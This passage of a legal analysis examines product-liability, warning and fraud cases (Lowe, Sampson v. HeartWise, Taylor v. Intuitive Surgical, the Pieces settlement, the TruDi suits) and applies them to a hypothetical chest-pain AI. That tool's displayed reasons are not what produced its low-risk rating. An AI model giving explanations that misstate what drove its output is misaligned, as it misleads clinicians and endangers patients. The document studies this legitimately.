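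Under this rule, the developer of the chest-pain tool could not win just by pointing out that the physician made the final decision. If the displayed reasons led to the discharge, the developer's fault set the discharge in motion. But that causal link would be harder for the patient to prove than for Lowe. Booth had already decided that Taylor needed monitoring, and the software prevented her decision from being carried out. The chest-pain physician had made no such decision before reading the rating, so a jury would have to infer that accurate reasons would have changed what the physician decided.

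### The 2009 complaint

Under Virginia law, a company must warn users if it knows or has reason to know that its product is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, unless the danger is obvious to them. Lowe's main evidence was a single complaint from 2009, in which a physician at another hospital reported that Cerner's software had overridden the intended start time for a drug, and the patient did not receive it until the next day. Cerner's staff then gave the start time a brighter colour on that hospital's screens so that physicians would notice it.

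The trial judge had treated the complaint as a request about font colour and noted that it did not mention any harm. The Fourth Circuit held that a jury could find that the complaint gave Cerner notice, because it showed that the software could override a physician's order. It did not matter whether the delay had harmed the 2009 patient.

The trial judge had also reasoned that the hospital was the user and should have known about a default it had set itself. But the duty to warn extends beyond the purchaser to other people whom the danger might ordinarily reach, and the appeal judges counted Booth as a user. Cerner may still have a "sophisticated user" defense, in which a seller tries to show that the buyer knew as much about the danger as the seller did and was responsible for protecting its own staff. Cerner had not raised that defense and would have to prove it.

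Boranian (2022), writing from the defense side, questions how one complaint with no reported harm could create a duty to warn when the hospital in Lowe had used the system for years without incident. A single complaint is thin evidence, and the best answer is that Cerner understood it well enough in 2009 to change the display for the hospital that complained.

### Judge Wilkinson's dissent

Judge Wilkinson thought Lowe had sued Cerner only because it had "a deep pocket". Virginia limits malpractice damages, and the settlement had not covered the cost of Taylor's care.

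He objected mainly on causation. The correct start time was on the list that Booth signed, and staff throughout the hospital had used the software for six years without a mishap. The nurses also made several mistakes unrelated to Cerner. Taylor's anaesthesiologist had written a separate note ordering the same monitoring, and nobody acted on it. Nobody questioned the delayed start, although it conflicted with two of Booth's other orders about Taylor's oxygen. If the staff would have ignored a correct order too, the software made no difference.

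Lowe's case is weakest on whether a correct order would have led to monitoring. The majority held that a jury could infer that it would have, which is plausible, but they did not really answer the difficulty that the anaesthesiologist's order was correct and did not lead to monitoring.

Wilkinson also wanted the trial judge to reconsider Cerner's motion under the right legal test and decide whether the experts could testify before any trial. A company that loses at summary judgment may pay an exorbitant settlement to avoid a jury sympathetic to the plaintiff. He feared that such suits would discourage products that make patients safer. Asking for a ruling on the experts first seems reasonable, since the design claim depended heavily on their testimony.

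One of Wilkinson's arguments would not apply to the chest-pain case. Booth could have found the 10:00 start by scrolling, but the chest-pain physician could not have found out that way that the rating was based mainly on the anxiety note. The argument about ordinary medical mistakes clearly does apply. If any competent physician would have kept the man for repeat tests, the developer will say that poor care, not the software, caused the harm.

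### Whether software is a product

Nobody in *Lowe* disputed that Cerner's software was a product. Boranian suggests this may be because Virginia does not allow strict product liability, so the patient has to prove negligence anyway. Whether software is a product matters more elsewhere, because strict liability generally covers only products.

According to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), most American decisions and the second and third Restatements of Torts suggest that intangible things such as computerised information are not products. The firm takes *Lowe* as a sign that the debate is far from settled, but the case is weak evidence because the judges had no reason to consider whether software is a product. A Florida court addressed the question more directly in *Garcia*, ruling that a chatbot can count as a product, but that case settled before an appeal.

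Two older cases about printed information may help more with AI rationales. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply strict liability to the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms. The court treated the book's contents as ideas, not a product. Ten years earlier, in *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen*, the same court had upheld product liability for an aeronautical chart after a plane crashed near Las Vegas. The chart's data were correct, but two of its diagrams appeared to be drawn to the same scale when they were not.

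The chest-pain screen is more like the pilot's chart. Its facts are also correct, and the harm comes from how it presents them. Physicians use the screen to make one decision, as pilots use a chart, rather than reading it for general knowledge.

### Standards for the reasons an AI tool displays

A patient suing over an unfaithful rationale would need an equivalent of the usability standards that supported Lowe's case. NIST 7804 itself might be enough for a tool built into a hospital's records system. The chest-pain tool gave weight to an old note without telling the physician, and "inadequate feedback about automation" describes that fairly well. However, the protocol is meant to find interface problems that lead users into error. Clinicians testing the chest-pain screen would read the two reasons without difficulty, so a usability study could pass it.

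NIST also published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the process that produced it. This is almost the definition of a faithful rationale, but it comes with no test procedure or pass mark, so a developer would compare it with the general engineering principle in the convertible case.

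An expert could answer by combining the principle with a published test and running that test on the actual tool. The deletion test is the obvious choice, preferably with the random-deletion control from *SAE-Audit*. That would avoid the ladder expert's mistake of criticising a product without testing it.

A research method is not an industry standard, and no known standard sets what share of a tool's reasons must pass. Jiang and colleagues found a shortage of faithfulness tests, which makes it hard to claim that the industry has agreed on a standard. Boranian raises a related worry about *Lowe*. Programmers can always improve software, and a company that met the certification criteria written for its product may still face an expert who applies a different standard. A developer of AI explanations has more reason to complain, because it can't look up what would satisfy a court.

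The patient may have a stronger argument based on users' expectations. A survey of emergency physicians could test whether most of them expect the displayed reasons to be the ones that produced the rating. The patient could also look for a rival tool that displays the factors its calculation actually uses. Such a tool would strengthen the claim, as Booth's experience with a competitor's software strengthened Lowe's claim.

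The developer would reply that, after the research on unfaithful rationales, informed clinicians no longer expect a model's explanation to reflect how it reached its answer. But in *Lowe*, the judges considered published research on default start times relevant to what users could reasonably expect, even though it also showed that experts knew of the danger. The same approach seems fair here, because few emergency physicians read studies of language models.

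### Research and complaints as notice

Published research would probably be weaker evidence of notice than the 2009 complaint was. Virginia courts accept an earlier incident as notice if the same or a similar defect caused it in substantially the same circumstances. A deletion test on exam questions differs greatly from an incident with a chest-pain tool. The test would be more persuasive if the developer had built the tool on a model tested this way.

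A plaintiff can prove notice without similar incidents, because the legal question is whether the company had reason to know of the danger. A developer that sells AI explanations to hospitals can be expected to follow research on whether such explanations are true, and the argument that it had notice grows stronger as more of that research is published.

The physician who complained in 2009 could see that a drug had started late, but a clinician who reads unfaithful reasons sees nothing wrong, so similar complaints will be rare. The clinician would more likely complain that the tool had rated a patient as low risk shortly before a heart attack. After *Lowe*, a developer would be unwise to record this as a wrong rating without examining the displayed reasons. The developer's own test results would give it the clearest notice of the problem, so it has a motive not to run the tests.

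Reports about medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also give notice. Reuters describes one alleging that Sonio Detect, AI software for prenatal ultrasound, mislabels fetal structures. The report describes no injuries, and Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio Detect, says the report does not indicate a safety issue. Under the reasoning in *Lowe*, if the fault is real, the report could count as notice even if no one was hurt.

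A developer might argue that the research has made the danger so well known that it is obvious to clinicians, which would remove the duty to warn. This argument seems unlikely to succeed, because the judges in *Lowe* thought a jury could find that Booth needed a warning even though the real start time appeared on the next screen. An influence is even less obvious when it doesn't appear on any screen.

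### What an adequate warning would say

Virginia law requires reasonable care to inform the user about the dangerous condition, which leaves plenty of room for vague warnings. For example, Medtronic says in the literature for its implantable heart monitors that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms or pauses, according to Reuters. This wording doesn't indicate how often the error happens.

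A warning about rationales could be much vaguer or much more specific. The following versions are for the chest-pain tool, with invented figures.

| Warning | What the physician could do with it |
|---|---|
| "Explanations may be inaccurate." | Check that the ECG and blood test are normal, which they are |
| "The reasons shown may not be what produced the rating." | Stop treating the reasons as support for the rating, without knowing how often they mislead |
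| "We tested 500 emergency patients rated low-risk for a heart attack. In 200, deleting every displayed reason did not change the rating." | Give the reasons little or no weight in this particular task |
| "Without an old note containing 'anxiety', this patient's rating would be high." | Disregard the rating and judge the man's chest pain without it |

The first version of the warning is close to useless here and may do harm. "Inaccurate" suggests that a stated fact could be false, so a conscientious physician would check the ECG and the blood test, find both normal, and become more confident in the rating. The physician in the example did this without any warning.

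The second version describes the right danger, but a developer could print it on every tool, good or bad, and physicians tend to ignore warnings that never vary. A measured rate for a named task is harder to dismiss, and it lets a hospital compare two tools before buying one.

The developer should word the rate carefully, because some physicians would misread "200 in 500" as the share of ratings that were wrong. The rate also depends on the test, because other reassuring entries in the chart can keep a rating low after the displayed reasons are deleted, even if the tool used them. The developer should therefore disclose what it deleted and how often deleting random entries changed the rating. An emergency physician would learn very little from a rate measured on exam questions, and a rate from last year's version of the tool might no longer hold.

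The fourth version is closest to the warning the judges had in mind in *Lowe*. They reasoned that a jury could infer that monitoring would have begun at once if Booth had learned that the software had overridden her start time. A general caution in a manual would not have told her that. To produce such a warning, the chest-pain tool could need many runs for each patient, with different entries removed each time. A developer that could identify the anxiety note in time to warn about it could instead display the note as the main reason. The patient's best claim is then about design, and perhaps no warning about the original screen would be good enough.

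The timing of a warning matters as well as its wording. A physician may not remember a warning that a hospital tool showed only once, during training a year ago.

### The TruDi lawsuits

Hogan Lovells suggests that cases about clinical tools without AI may offer guidance for cases about AI. The lawsuits over TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgeons, may eventually show how much guidance *Lowe* offers. Acclarent announced in 2021 that it had added AI to TruDi. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

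Marc Dean performed both operations. Erin Ralph's took place on June 23, 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026), and Donna Fernihough's took place on May 19, 2023, according to its *Incident 1528* (2026). Each woman alleges that the surgery injured a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, and that she then had a stroke. No court is known to have ruled on whether TruDi or its AI was at fault. Reuters could not independently verify the allegations, and a court order keeps some of the supporting material confidential.

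| Allegation | Made by | Response or evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| TruDi misinformed Dean about where his instruments were | Ralph | Acclarent denies the allegations |
| Dean told Acclarent, before it added AI, that some issues needed resolving | Fernihough | Reuters could not establish whether he did |
| Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology | Fernihough | Acclarent denies the allegations |
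| Acclarent's president wanted AI as "a marketing tool" | Fernihough | The former president did not respond to Reuters |

FDA records confirm that TruDi has sometimes displayed positions wrongly. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a mismatch between the position shown on screen and the real tip of a curette, a scraping instrument. The FDA attributed the fault to a software design change. But that recall involved a curette and one software version, and it began in September 2023, after both operations. A second recall (FDA, 2025) covers an adapter that, in some combinations, may make the system less accurate than specified. Neither recall mentions AI or shows what happened to Ralph or Fernihough.

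The plaintiffs appear to have more evidence of notice than Lowe had. Before the AI was added, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury over about three years. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These reports do not establish causes, several may concern the same incident, and the increase could partly reflect more operations. Ralph's surgery took place about eight months after Acclarent announced the AI, and reports filed after the surgery could not have alerted the company in time. Fernihough could cite everything Acclarent had heard by May 2023, possibly including Ralph's stroke.

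Dean's alleged warning to Acclarent about unresolved problems could help Fernihough with one claim and hurt her with another. If he did warn the company, it had notice from an expert user. But a surgeon who already knew of the problems may not have needed a warning, which would weaken her failure-to-warn claim and leave her relying on the design claim. Acclarent also paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. Fernihough's lawyers might use those payments to argue that he lacked the independent judgment assumed by the learned intermediary rule.

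It is also unclear who is responsible for the design. Acclarent says it only distributed TruDi. The FDA lists Acclarent under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer" in the 2023 recall, but names Biosense Webster as the original applicant for the device's clearance. Fernihough has sued several manufacturers as well as Acclarent.

Before suing, Ralph's lawyers sought to question an Acclarent representative about the AI and who had supplied it, partly because they feared that federal law would displace her claim and that a federal court would dismiss it early. A trial judge allowed the questioning, but the Texas Court of Appeals reversed that order in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024), two weeks before her deadline to sue. The court held that she had not shown why the benefit of questioning the company outweighed the burden. It did not consider whether TruDi was defective.

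Ralph at least had some evidence to start from. Her lawyer told the court that surgeons had complained of ending up in the wrong parts of the sinus, and that Dean's records showed he did not know he was near the carotid artery. In the chest-pain case, the physician's records would show a low rating and two true reasons for it, and the man's lawyers would have to decide whether to sue the developer on that evidence.

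## Sampson v. HeartWise and the Pieces settlement: contracts and advertising

Before deciding whether to sue the developer, lawyers for the man with chest pain would want to see its contract with the hospital and its advertising. A company may advertise how much its tool can do but state in the licence that clinicians make every decision. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, an Alabama case about heart-screening software, the licence helped the developer defeat a negligence claim, but its website exposed it to a fraud claim.

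### Joshua Sampson's "normal" ultrasound

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he had his heart checked in August 2015. His father had died the previous December, aged 56, of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether anyone had inherited it. His sister, a nurse, recommended the HeartWise programme at Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville owned by two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. According to the Alabama Supreme Court's opinion of May 2023, reproduced in FindLaw's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, the programme worked like this:

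1. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests, including a limited ultrasound of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.
2. They sent the measurements to HeartWise in Austin, Texas. According to Saylor, they did not send the ultrasound images.
3. HeartWise staff typed the measurements into software, which applied a physician's protocols and labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal".
4. HeartWise returned the report to the clinic without any doctor of its own reviewing it.

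Sampson's report listed the ultrasound as "normal". Saylor looked over the report, and on September 18 a nurse practitioner went through it with Sampson. His mother, who was there, testified that when he asked whether he was healthy and could go on and live his life, the nurse practitioner said yes. Seventeen days later he collapsed at home and died. A private autopsy attributed his death to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition. Saylor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film while Sampson was alive.

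The case applies to AI rationales only by analogy, because the software applied a doctor's protocols and "normal" is a result rather than a reason. But the clinic, like the chest-pain physician, had a reassuring report from software it did not control. HeartWise's comparison of its programme to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets, is too generous because the programme supplied a conclusion instead of an image. The clinic could at least have looked at its own film, whereas the chest-pain physician had no equivalent way to discover the anxiety note's role.

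### Why the negligence claim against HeartWise failed

Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and both doctors for wrongful death. The trial judge granted all of them summary judgment. The Alabama Supreme Court upheld summary judgment for HeartWise on the negligence claim, and the licence was only one of its reasons.

Under the licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the measurements correctly and send back the report. The judges concluded that the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing patients and referring them to specialists.

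However, they also said HeartWise would have been responsible if it had entered the data wrongly or if its software had contained inaccurate protocols. They agreed that a material mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient. But Alicia Sampson had alleged neither error. Her complaint accused HeartWise of misreading the tests, missing the diagnosis and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist, which were the doctors' tasks. On appeal her lawyers argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but they had not pleaded that either.

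Sampson's own experts did not fault the software. Jared Ellis, a family doctor, criticised HeartWise for calling its tests comprehensive, but never testified that the report should have flagged a heart problem. Joseph Salloum, a cardiologist, testified that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through it. "I'm not criticizing HeartWise," he said. Nobody proved that the software wrongly classified Sampson as normal, although Stanford HAI describes it that way. The measurements or the protocols could have been wrong, or the limited ultrasound could have been within the normal range.

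The last reason was specific to Alabama. A state statute governs claims of negligent medical care, and Alicia Sampson had conceded that it did not cover HeartWise. The negligence she described was in medical care, so she could not hold HeartWise liable for it.

The man with chest pain could avoid most of these problems. He would need to allege that the developer's software gave too much weight to an old note and displayed reasons that had not produced the rating, and he would need an expert who had tested the software to testify to both faults. The developer would answer that its licence left the physician to interpret those reasons. That answer seems weak, because a physician can't make an inaccurate list of reasons accurate by interpreting it. If the developer is responsible for the accuracy of its protocols, it should also be responsible for giving an accurate account of what produced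 a rating.

A developer that promised a hospital accurate explanations might owe the same duty to patients who had never seen the contract. Alicia Sampson relied on *Lance, Inc. v. Ramanauskas* (1999), in which a motel vending machine electrocuted a child, and the parents had evidence that the distributor had agreed with the motel to keep the machine safe. The Alabama Supreme Court held in that case that a company that takes on a duty in a contract also owes it to outsiders whom a breach could foreseeably injure. The judges in *Sampson* did not reject that principle, but they found no evidence that HeartWise had performed any of its own tasks badly.

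### The website and the fraud claim

HeartWise told the court that its product was a screening programme, not a diagnostic one, but it had promised patients in its brochure an assessment that "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease. The complaint listed other claims, including that the programme could detect conditions with "hidden" symptoms and gave a 360-degree view of a person's health.

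To prove fraud in Alabama, a plaintiff must show a false statement about a material existing fact, reasonable reliance on it, and damage as a proximate consequence. State law also treats false statements made "by mistake and innocently" as fraud if the other party acts on them.

HeartWise first argued that any fraud claim ended when Joshua Sampson died. The judges disagreed, because his widow alleged that the fraud had contributed to his death, which made it part of her wrongful-death claim. HeartWise's other argument in the trial court was that he had not relied on its advertising. It did not dispute there that the statements were false or that they caused the death, so the Alabama Supreme Court did not decide either question.

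The evidence of reliance came from his mother, Michelle Sampson, who testified that after her daughter recommended HeartWise, the family probably looked at its website together and then decided to go. She also testified that she did not "specifically know" what her son had read, and that he would have gone on his sister's recommendation alone. On the clinic's intake form, he said he had heard about HeartWise from his sister and left the "internet" box blank.

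The majority acknowledged that the mother's testimony was somewhat contradictory. At summary judgment, though, they had to view it in the light most favourable to the widow, and a fair-minded person could conclude that the website had helped persuade her husband. Justice Cook dissented on this point, arguing that the widow needed evidence that her husband had read a particular false statement and changed his plans because of it. Cook's argument is stronger on the facts, since nobody could identify a sentence that Sampson had read.

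The fraud claim against the clinic failed because it rested on a sign and brochures in the waiting room. Sampson saw them after arriving for his appointment, and there was no evidence that he would have left if he hadn't seen them.

| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Failed, for the reasons above | Revived, because a jury could find that the website helped persuade Sampson |
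| The clinic | Revived, because the clinic had never asked for summary judgment on it | Failed, because the sign and brochures did not change what he did |
| Nixon and Saylor | Revived, for the same reason as the claim against the clinic | None alleged |

Short accounts of the case tend to leave out the fraud claim. Bettelheim reports that the developer wasn't held liable because its license left final decisions to doctors, and Hogan Lovells cites the case only for the license defense. Justia's summary of *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* includes the revived fraud claim, which meant HeartWise could still be held liable even though it had defeated the negligence claim.

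The court revived the negligence claims for a procedural reason. The doctors and the clinic had asked for summary judgment only on fraud, so the trial judge should not have dismissed the negligence claims as well. Two justices would have let the error stand because the widow had not first raised it with the trial judge. Stanford HAI says the case could go to trial on the allegation that the physicians should have scrutinised the software's output or reached the right answer themselves. But because the ruling was procedural, it gives no guidance on whether a clinician may rely on a "normal" result from software.

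The case went back to the trial court in Marshall County. No verdict, settlement or later ruling is known as of December 2026. Alabama allows only punitive damages for wrongful death, so any award would depend on how badly the defendants had behaved rather than on the family's losses.

### When only the clinician has seen the advertising

Advertising may have influenced Joshua Sampson's choice of clinic. The man with chest pain went to the nearest emergency department and never saw the developer's website. He can't win the fraud claim if it requires that he himself relied on what the developer claimed there.

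The hospital and the physician did rely on the developer's statements, or at least could have. Cook noted in a footnote that Alicia Sampson had not alleged that any health professional recommended HeartWise because of a false statement. He did not decide whether such an allegation would have succeeded. Section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* offers some support for it. Under that section, someone who negligently gives false information can be liable if another person reasonably acts on it and the action physically harms a third party whom it foreseeably endangered. Not all states accept this rule, and no court is known to have applied it to an AI rationale.

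It fits the chest-pain case quite well. If the screen displayed "normal ECG" and "normal blood test" under the heading "Reasons for this rating", the developer was making a statement to the person who would act on it. Because the hospital's log would show that the physician had opened that screen, the patient would not have to rely on a relative's memory of browsing a website. He would still have to prove that the statement led to the discharge, which is as difficult as in his other claims.

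### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

A state can act against misleading advertising before anyone is hurt. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time, according to the attorney general's press release.

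The dispute was about hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements that generative AI presents as fact. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number. Without definitions, a hospital could not tell how a critical hallucination differed from a severe one, or whether the company was counting summaries, sentences or individual facts.

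Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the advertised rate of less than 1 in 100,000 was per summary, fewer than about 54 of them would have contained a severe hallucination. To be 95% confident that the true rate is that low, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries against the patients' records and find no severe hallucinations.

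Paxton's press release accuses Pieces of "deceptive claims" but describes the metrics only as "likely inaccurate". The settlement is milder, alleging that the claims "may have violated" the state's consumer protection law (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). In the settlement, Pieces denies any violation (Troutman Pepper, 2024).

The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written undertaking that the company files with a Texas district court for approval, under the statute reproduced in Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.58*. Its main terms are these:

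- Pieces must disclose accurately how accurate its products are.
- Pieces must explain clearly what its advertised metrics mean or, as an alternative, have a third-party auditor substantiate them.
- Pieces must make sure that hospital staff who use its products to treat patients understand how far to rely on them.
- The undertaking lasts five years, although the attorney general can rescind it after one year if the company asks.

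The undertaking carries no civil penalties, according to National Law Review, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces stressed it had not made a financial settlement. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", stands by its hallucination rate and believes the press release misrepresents the undertaking. It described the rate as the undertaking's "sole focus", whereas Paxton's office had also accused the company of misleading hospitals about safety.

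The case shows that a state may ask a developer to support its figures with evidence. No court decided whether Pieces' figures were right, so the case does not establish that the company misled anyone. The question that divided the judges in *Sampson* did not arise, because Paxton's office did not have to identify a patient who had read the advertising and acted on it.

### Testing the promise that a tool "shows its reasoning"

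A hallucination rate doesn't measure faithfulness. On the chest-pain screen, the ECG and blood test were normal, so the developer could truthfully advertise that the display contained no hallucinations, even though it gave the wrong reasons for the model's output. A hospital that cares about faithfulness needs a separate figure, such as how often the displayed reasons fail the deletion test.

A developer that advertises a tool that "shows its reasoning" is making a factual claim. An expert can test that claim by deleting the displayed reasons or planting a cue in the record. If the rating usually depends on something the screen leaves out, the claim is false in its ordinary meaning.

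The developer could defend the phrase as sales talk. Courts generally don't treat vague praise as a statement of fact, so a slogan like HeartWise's "a wholehearted approach to living" is safe. "Explainable AI" might also be vague enough. "Lists the factors that produced each rating" is clearly too specific, and "shows its reasoning" is closer to that than to the slogan.

A developer could also argue that "reasoning" means the text a language model generates before its answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that an influence missing from the visible answer can appear in that text. But a developer relying on this meaning would have to display the text, and it may be unable to if it licenses the model from another company.

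### Whether this liability encourages measurement or silence

A company can be liable for misrepresentation only if it has made a representation. Pieces could probably have done much of what it agreed to in the settlement by removing the hallucination rates from its advertising. A developer whose tool failed the deletion test for 40% of patients would have a similar choice. Publishing the result would reduce its sales, and advertising the explanations as faithful would risk a lawsuit. Its least expensive option would be to keep the explanation feature but stop advertising the explanations as faithful.

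Where fraud requires knowledge or recklessness, the developer has the same motive not to test as it has under the duty to warn. Alabama's rule on innocent misstatements weakens that motive, because a developer that advertises faithful reasons can be liable even if it sincerely believed they were faithful. The rule gives a developer a reason to test only if it plans to make that claim.

A developer that says nothing can still be liable for failing to warn of a danger it should have known about. Hospitals can also refuse to buy without evidence. The Texas terms suggest that they should ask what the metric counts, how the company calculated it and who checked it. If one developer published a good result for faithfulness, hospitals might start asking its competitors for theirs. This would work better if developers used the same test, but there is no agreed one yet.

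A developer that displays reasons can't avoid making a claim, because the heading above them is one. But it could easily change "Reasons for this rating" to "Relevant findings from the chart". The new heading would be more honest, and a careful physician might notice the difference, though many would probably still assume that the findings explained the rating. Liability for misrepresentation therefore seems more likely to lead developers to word their claims carefully than to test their explanations, except when they want to advertise a performance figure.

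### Terms that bind a patient who never signed

The man with chest pain did not sign the contract between the developer and the hospital. As a rule, two companies can't sign away a third person's right to sue, but their contract can still affect his case.

| Term | Effect between developer and hospital | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians make all final decisions | Divides up the work | Does not bar a claim, but a court may use it to decide who was responsible for what, as in *Sampson* |
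| Disclaimer of warranties, or a cap on damages | Limits what the hospital can recover from the developer | Normally does not limit his own injury claim |
| Entire-agreement clause | Can keep promises made in a brochure out of the contract | Does not bind him, or a state attorney general |
| Indemnity clause | Decides which company finally pays | Does not stop him suing either company, but may affect whether he can collect |

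A disclaimer on the screen works differently from one in a contract. If the tool displays "use independent clinical judgment", the patient has not waived any claim, but the developer can argue that the sentence warned the physician. It can also argue that a physician who read the sentence could not reasonably rely on the displayed reasons. The second argument is awkward for a company that displays reasons to help physicians judge the tool's ratings.

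People who use a health chatbot at home are in a weaker position because they usually accept the company's terms before using it. Even then, Reed Smith's *AI Enters the Exam Room*, written by defense lawyers, says that "disclaimers alone may not resolve the liability analysis".

An indemnity clause is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Stanford HAI suggests that developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. Suppose the man wins $2 million from the hospital, and the developer has agreed to cover output errors. He collects from the hospital, which then claims the money from the developer. If the developer is a small company without insurance, the hospital may never get it back. Stanford HAI therefore recommends that contracts set minimum insurance. According to Bettelheim, the AMA wants laws requiring AI companies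 to carry adequate insurance.

That division between output errors and misuse might not settle who is liable for an unfaithful rationale. The hospital would call the wrong rating and its false explanation an output error, while the developer would call the physician's trust in the explanation misuse, because the licence required independent judgment. A hospital could prevent this dispute by defining "output" to include the displayed reasons and having the developer promise that those reasons produced the rating. Its ability to get such terms would depend on its bargaining power.

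A hospital with a generous indemnity has less reason to check the tool itself, because it expects the developer to pay. Stanford HAI recommends that contracts also set out the hospital's duty to monitor the tool in use. If the indemnity depended on that monitoring, including deletion tests on data from the hospital's own patients, a hospital that skipped the tests would lose its cover.

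## Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical and the hospital's liability

A hospital can monitor an AI tool properly only if it knows how the tool tends to fail. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), a case about a surgical robot, the Washington Supreme Court held that a company that sells a hospital a dangerous medical device must warn the hospital as well as the physician who uses it. The robot gave no advice and displayed no reasons, so the case applies to AI explanations only by analogy.

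### Fred Taylor's operation

On September 9, 2008, Scott Bildsten removed Fred Taylor's cancerous prostate with a da Vinci robot that belonged to Harrison Medical Center. Bildsten had 15 years' experience of open prostate surgery, but he had done only two prostate operations with the robot, both under supervision. Taylor's was his first unsupervised operation with it. Experts later testified that surgeons become confident with the machine after 150 to 250 procedures.

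The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, advised surgeons to start with simple cases. It told them to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt them steeply head down. Taylor's index was 39, and he had already had three such operations. Bildsten did not tilt him because of his weight. Taylor suffered a torn rectum, respiratory failure, kidney failure and an infection. He could no longer walk unaided, and he died about four years later.

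Taylor sued the surgeon, the hospital and Intuitive, among others, and his widow continued the case. Every defendant except Intuitive settled. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten, but the trial judge had refused to tell jurors that the company also had a duty to warn the hospital. The Washington Supreme Court threw out the verdict by six votes to three and ordered a new trial. No verdict from a second trial is known.

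### Why the hospital needed its own warning

Washington's product liability statute requires adequate warnings "with the product" but does not specify who should receive them. The majority reasoned that the warnings should go to the purchaser, the hospital, which owns and maintains the machine and decides which surgeons may use it. The judges added that an aircraft manufacturer would not give the manual only to the pilots. Harrison required two supervised operations, while Tacoma General required three and Swedish Medical Center four. A hospital that knows the risks can tighten its rule.

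Intuitive relied on the learned intermediary rule, but the judges held that this rule concerns warnings to patients. A physician is supposed to tell the patient about a device's risks, but is not responsible for telling the hospital. The judges also held that strict liability, not negligence, governs whether the warnings were adequate.

Justice Madsen, dissenting, agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning and that strict liability applied. But in her view only the hospital could sue over that duty, and Taylor's widow had already settled her claims against the hospital. Madsen added that a device manufacturer owes its duty to warn to the physician, not the patient. Yet patients often sue manufacturers for failing to warn physicians, and the jury in this case had decided such a claim. Madsen did not explain why a patient could sue over a failure to warn the physician but not over a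 failure to warn the hospital.

Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, objects on more practical grounds that warning the hospital would not have helped Taylor, because a hospital does not choose the operation for each patient. Bildsten already had the warnings and admitted that Taylor "was not an optimal candidate". Even so, a better-informed hospital might have required Bildsten to do more supervised operations first, in which case an experienced surgeon would have been in the room for Taylor's operation.

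The Washington State Hospital Association took Intuitive's side, arguing that hospitals are not best placed to decide which procedure a patient should have. The rule it opposed gives hospitals more information, but a hospital that has received a warning also has more to explain if it does nothing.

### A developer that knows its rationales are unreliable

Suppose the developer of the chest-pain tool had found that the tool's displayed reasons failed a deletion test in 40% of cases, and disclosed this only in a manual for physicians. Under *Taylor*, the patient could argue that the developer should have told the hospital too. In *Lowe*, the judges extended the duty to warn from the hospital that bought the software to the physician who used it. *Taylor* extends the duty from the physician to the hospital, so a careful developer would warn both.

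Miller's objection is much weaker here. The hospital could have protected every patient at once by hiding the displayed reasons or, if the software allowed it, by keeping old notes out of the tool's input, and no single physician could do either.

Causation would also depend on different witnesses. The patient could read the minutes of the meetings about the tool and question the people who bought and installed it, instead of relying only on a physician with mixed motives. The hospital would have a motive too, since testifying that it would have acted on a warning shifts blame to the developer. The developer's lawyer would then ask why the hospital had not tested the tool itself.

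The developer would have several answers. The majority stressed that the robot was "extremely complex and inherently dangerous", and a screen that displays a risk rating may not seem to fit that description. Hospitals also usually license software rather than own it, although they need to know its risks either way. Finally, the statute covers products, and whether software is a product remains unsettled.

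The developer might also blame the physician. The Washington judges allowed the jury to consider whether Bildsten's negligence was a superseding cause, because he had ignored very specific warnings. A physician who disregarded a warning to "use independent clinical judgment" would not have ignored anything so specific. Washington courts have also allowed this defense where the manufacturer did not foresee that the user would disregard its warning. A developer that knows the research on automation bias would have trouble claiming it did not foresee this.

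### Whether other states follow *Taylor*

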